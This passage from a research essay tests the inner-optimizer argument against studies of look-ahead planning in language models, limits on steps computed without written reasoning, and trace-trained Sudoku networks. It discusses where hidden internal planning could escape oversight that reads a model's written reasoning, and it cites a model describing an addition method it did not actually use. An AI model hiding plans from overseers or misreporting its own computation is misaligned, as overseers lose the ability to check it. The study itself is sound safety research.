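*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a probe can detect a plan that a model doesn't use. Ma and Rui tested models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break much better than from those at later positions. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63 percent of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost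 no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models kept reading the rhyme from the last word of the first line, where the same kind of edit worked well.

Even in Gemma-3-27B, the evidence supports a weaker claim than the "rabbit" result. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the rhyme word to the line break, and copying only the information they carry reproduced about 90 percent of the effect. Moving the rhyme sound to the line break is useful preparation, but it isn't the same as choosing a word and writing toward it. The test also used only five pairs of poems, and success rates ranged from 40 to 90 percent across pairs.

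In general prose, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequency. So the kind of look-ahead found in verse occurs where the form of the text imposes a constraint that the model can identify early, rather than all the time. Free prose may rarely impose such a constraint.

It is also uncertain how much of this planning comes from prediction. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares models on rhymes and question answering and finds some signs of planning even in the smallest ones, but its measures of planning rise with instruction tuning as well as with model size. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Qwen-3 models had also been through such later training, so the planning found in them can't show that next-token prediction was enough to produce it.

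### How many steps fit between two tokens

To test whether a predictor can hide a long plan, researchers need to know how many consecutive steps a model can carry out without writing anything. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured this in *The Depth Ceiling* with star-shaped graphs, in which several equally long branches start at one center. The prompt lists the links and names the end point of one branch, and the model must immediately give the first point on that branch. If the branches are A–B–C and D–E–F and the end point is F, the answer is D. The branches look alike near the center, so a model that can't trace a whole branch can only guess.

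| Model | Longest branch, no written steps |
|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B, with further training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-4o, with further training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, solved examples in the prompt, reasoning switched off | 7 |

Each figure is the longest branch length at which a model does detectably better than chance for some number of branches, not a length it handles reliably. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, reached length five without examples. Outsiders can't retrain it, so its true limit may be higher. But an enormous increase in model size added only a few steps. When models could write out the walk back from the end point, they solved branches of length 20 after 20 training updates.

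The task is easier than search because the model has only one link to follow at each point as it walks backward from F, so it never has to choose. Attention patterns in the small transformer suggest that it traced the branch this way. The ceiling therefore applies to a plain chain of lookups. An internal search would have to follow such a chain for each option and then compare the results, though it could process the options in parallel. Two deductions, enough to expose the dead end in row 8, are well under this ceiling, but a plan of several dozen steps that depend on each other exceeds it.

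Xu and colleagues also distinguish what a network can compute from what training finds. Models trained directly on branches of length six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, but models trained on shorter branches beat chance at length eight. So the weights could hold a procedure that works at that length, even though gradient descent didn't find it from the longer problems alone. On those problems, the training signal doesn't reward a network until every step works, which is the obstacle Hubinger and colleagues anticipated for premise 4, the claim that training finds the search.

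Ordinary text is easier to learn from than this, because it mixes easy and hard problems. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that small transformers trained on such a mixture had traced at least 15 steps in one pass. A model trained on web text could in principle build up to longer chains in the same way. The GPT-5.4 result suggests that this hasn't happened much for path tracing, although the model's training data presumably included many short chains. Whether the limit applies to other kinds of reasoning is an open question.

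### Large models on Sudoku

Large models' Sudoku scores also depend heavily on what they write down. Giannoulis and colleagues gave random puzzles to five language models and report that none solved any. GPT-4o got the most cells right, 44.62 percent, in 1.6 seconds per puzzle. The three models built for reasoning took more than four minutes per puzzle and did no better. According to the researchers, these models couldn't revise their work after a wrong inference, so they often ended with contradictory boards.

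Those zeros are out of date, since the newest model in the test was Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Waugh's test of March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the best Sudoku result, 33.3 percent, at its highest reasoning setting. That figure covers both of Waugh's modes. In June 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest listed the same model as the leader for single answers, at 20 percent. There are 15 puzzles of each kind, so these percentages correspond to five and three solved puzzles. A score of three out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 4 to 48 percent.

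The Aggregate Digest reported in March 2026 that GPT-5 had the highest score, 25.7 percent, on the nine-by-nine puzzles in SudokuBench, another collection. If this is the Sudoku-Bench that Waugh describes, its puzzles are variants with unusual rules that require a flash of insight, so the score doesn't measure ability on ordinary grids. Both sets of scores are also for models that OpenAI has since replaced.

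None of these figures is directly comparable with the 98.9 percent of the small network trained on guesses and dead ends. Waugh's puzzles come from human setters on a Japanese community site, and his models were given the board as plain text and had to answer with a list of mouse clicks. Even so, format alone does not easily explain why a network with 42 million weights, trained only on solver traces, became a very good solver of random Sudoku while networks trained on much of the web did not become reliable at solving Sudoku in a single answer.

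Sudoku bears on premise 2, the claim that a good predictor must reproduce the results of the planning behind a text. The web contains many Sudoku puzzles and solutions, so predicting it perfectly would require solving them. But failing to solve them adds only a tiny part of a model's total prediction loss, and web pages mostly leave out the steps that would make the skill learnable. Large models seem to have become excellent predictors of text overall without being able to solve these puzzles.

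Written reasoning, the text a model produces for itself before it answers, helps large language models solve some puzzles they otherwise fail. Of Waugh's 300 puzzles, GPT-5.2 solved one in a single answer without reasoning and 81 at its highest reasoning setting. The trace-trained networks depend on the text they generate in a similar way, although a large model's reasoning is free-form and comes partly from later training.

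A model's text isn't always a record of its computation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced how it reached 95. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, and another determined that it ended in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned that explanation from human explanations of addition, though it had learned to add in some other way.

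Unlike a solver trace, the explanation came after the answer, so the answer didn't depend on it. In a trace, later steps need the earlier ones because the text is the network's only record of its guesses. Xu and colleagues argue that long plans put large models in a similar position, which would allow overseers to read the plans. They cite work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't do the task without it. Their argument holds for tasks that exceed the ceiling they measured, but it doesn't cover short calculations, such as working out a sum or a rhyme, that fit inside a few passes.

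### Do the puzzle results support the argument?

The optimistic case for the inner-optimizer argument is that prediction alone produced networks that solve hard problems. Researchers trained them only to predict text, with no reward for a finished grid, and the networks learned to guess, detect contradictions and backtrack. If a network with 42 million weights can learn this from a few million puzzles, a much larger one trained on most of human writing should be able to learn it too.

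The experiments support a version of premise 2. A network that accurately predicts a solver's steps also reproduces its results, and the SAT networks of Pan and colleagues wrote traces that were valid from beginning to end in most tests. The experiments also support premise 4 when the procedure appears in the text. Training produced something that works like DPLL, or close to it. The large models of Xu and colleagues are further evidence, since they quickly learned to trace 20 steps once the steps were written out.

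But the argument depends on a network recovering planning that its training text leaves out, and the evidence for that is much weaker. The traces of Shah and colleagues come closest to this case, since they omit the eliminations. Their network solved most of its puzzles, but all of them could be solved using patterns that it could have learned as rules. The argument also depends on the search happening inside the network, at least under the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, but training on full traces produced a network that writes out the solver's search.

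Written search can still be harmful, even though it falls outside the definition. A language model that writes a list of plans, scores them and acts on the best one is searching, and its choices matter as much as if the search were internal. But people can read a written search, and its criterion may appear in the text. Puzzle networks are good evidence that next-token training can produce this kind of search when the training data includes examples of it. They don't support premise 5, because the examples supplied the criterion.

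### Do they weaken it?

A skeptic could draw the opposite conclusion from the same networks. Researchers who looked inside them found a record of rows, columns and boxes, and detectors for cells with one candidate left. No one has observed guessing or backtracking outside the text the networks write. If gradient descent built rules even for a task that programmers normally solve by search, premise 3 looks doubtful.

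Studies of large models strengthen this case. Models do arithmetic by combining rules of thumb, and Hanna and Ameisen found planning that worked on one task but not another. Rules and multi-step computation can also coexist. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that it first identified Texas, then used that to get Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered Sacramento. On the original prompt, the model also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two steps.

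However, the absence of search in the Sudoku network is only weak evidence against premises 3 and 4. Nobody has tested what happens at a guess, and the training traces gave the network no reason to compare guesses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network trained on such traces had a 10 percent chance of searching internally if the premises were right about large models, and no chance if they were wrong. A thorough examination that found no search would then multiply the odds of the premises by 0.9, lowering a probability of 50 percent to about 47 percent.

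Some newer results also don't fit the idea that models learn only a collection of rules. A model that learns to trace five steps and then beats chance at eight has learned something it can repeat, not a separate rule for each length. Using the "rabbit" features, experimenters could choose the word a model wrote toward. Chess and Sokoban networks show that gradient descent can produce look-ahead when the training target depends on hidden consequences. So the Sudoku results weaken the idea that training will produce a search whenever one would work, but they give little evidence about tasks that rules alone can't solve.

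The puzzle results give reason to doubt the common inference that a model with an impressive score has learned a general procedure. Anyone who infers an internal planner from a large model's performance on a task should first ask how well rules alone would do on that task, which nobody knows for most of what large models do.

### Or do they hardly bear on it?

Another response is that neither side should cite the puzzle networks, because they lack the features the argument is about. Their traces don't reward internal search, the rules supply the objective, and none of the text in their data comes from an agent with aims in the world. On this view, the networks are interesting for other reasons.

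This is largely right about premises 1, 2 and 5, which these experiments can hardly test.

The argument goes too far on premises 3 and 4. Only some of the studies lack an incentive for hidden work. Traces that omit eliminations reward it, and so does the backdoor penalty of Giannoulis and colleagues. Researchers can vary what a trace contains while keeping the puzzle the same, which they can't do with web text, so these experiments can measure how the incentive affects what a network learns.

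The large-model studies have their own limitation, which makes the smaller networks more useful. Researchers have examined the internals of models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and open models with up to 70 billion weights, but these are well behind the leading systems, and planning seems to increase with size. In these studies, researchers examined GPT-5.4 only through its answers. A negative result in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights might therefore not hold for a model many times larger. When a commercial product does show planning, it is still unclear which stage of training was responsible.

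That question about stages matters most for premise 5. If a large model had a stable objective, it would most likely come from the training that follows prediction, in which developers reward the model for its own actions over long tasks. This training gives the model one aim across many contexts, rewards planning more directly and lets its mistakes affect what comes next. The Sudoku networks did not go through this stage, so their lack of goals is no reason to expect that a model that did would lack them too.
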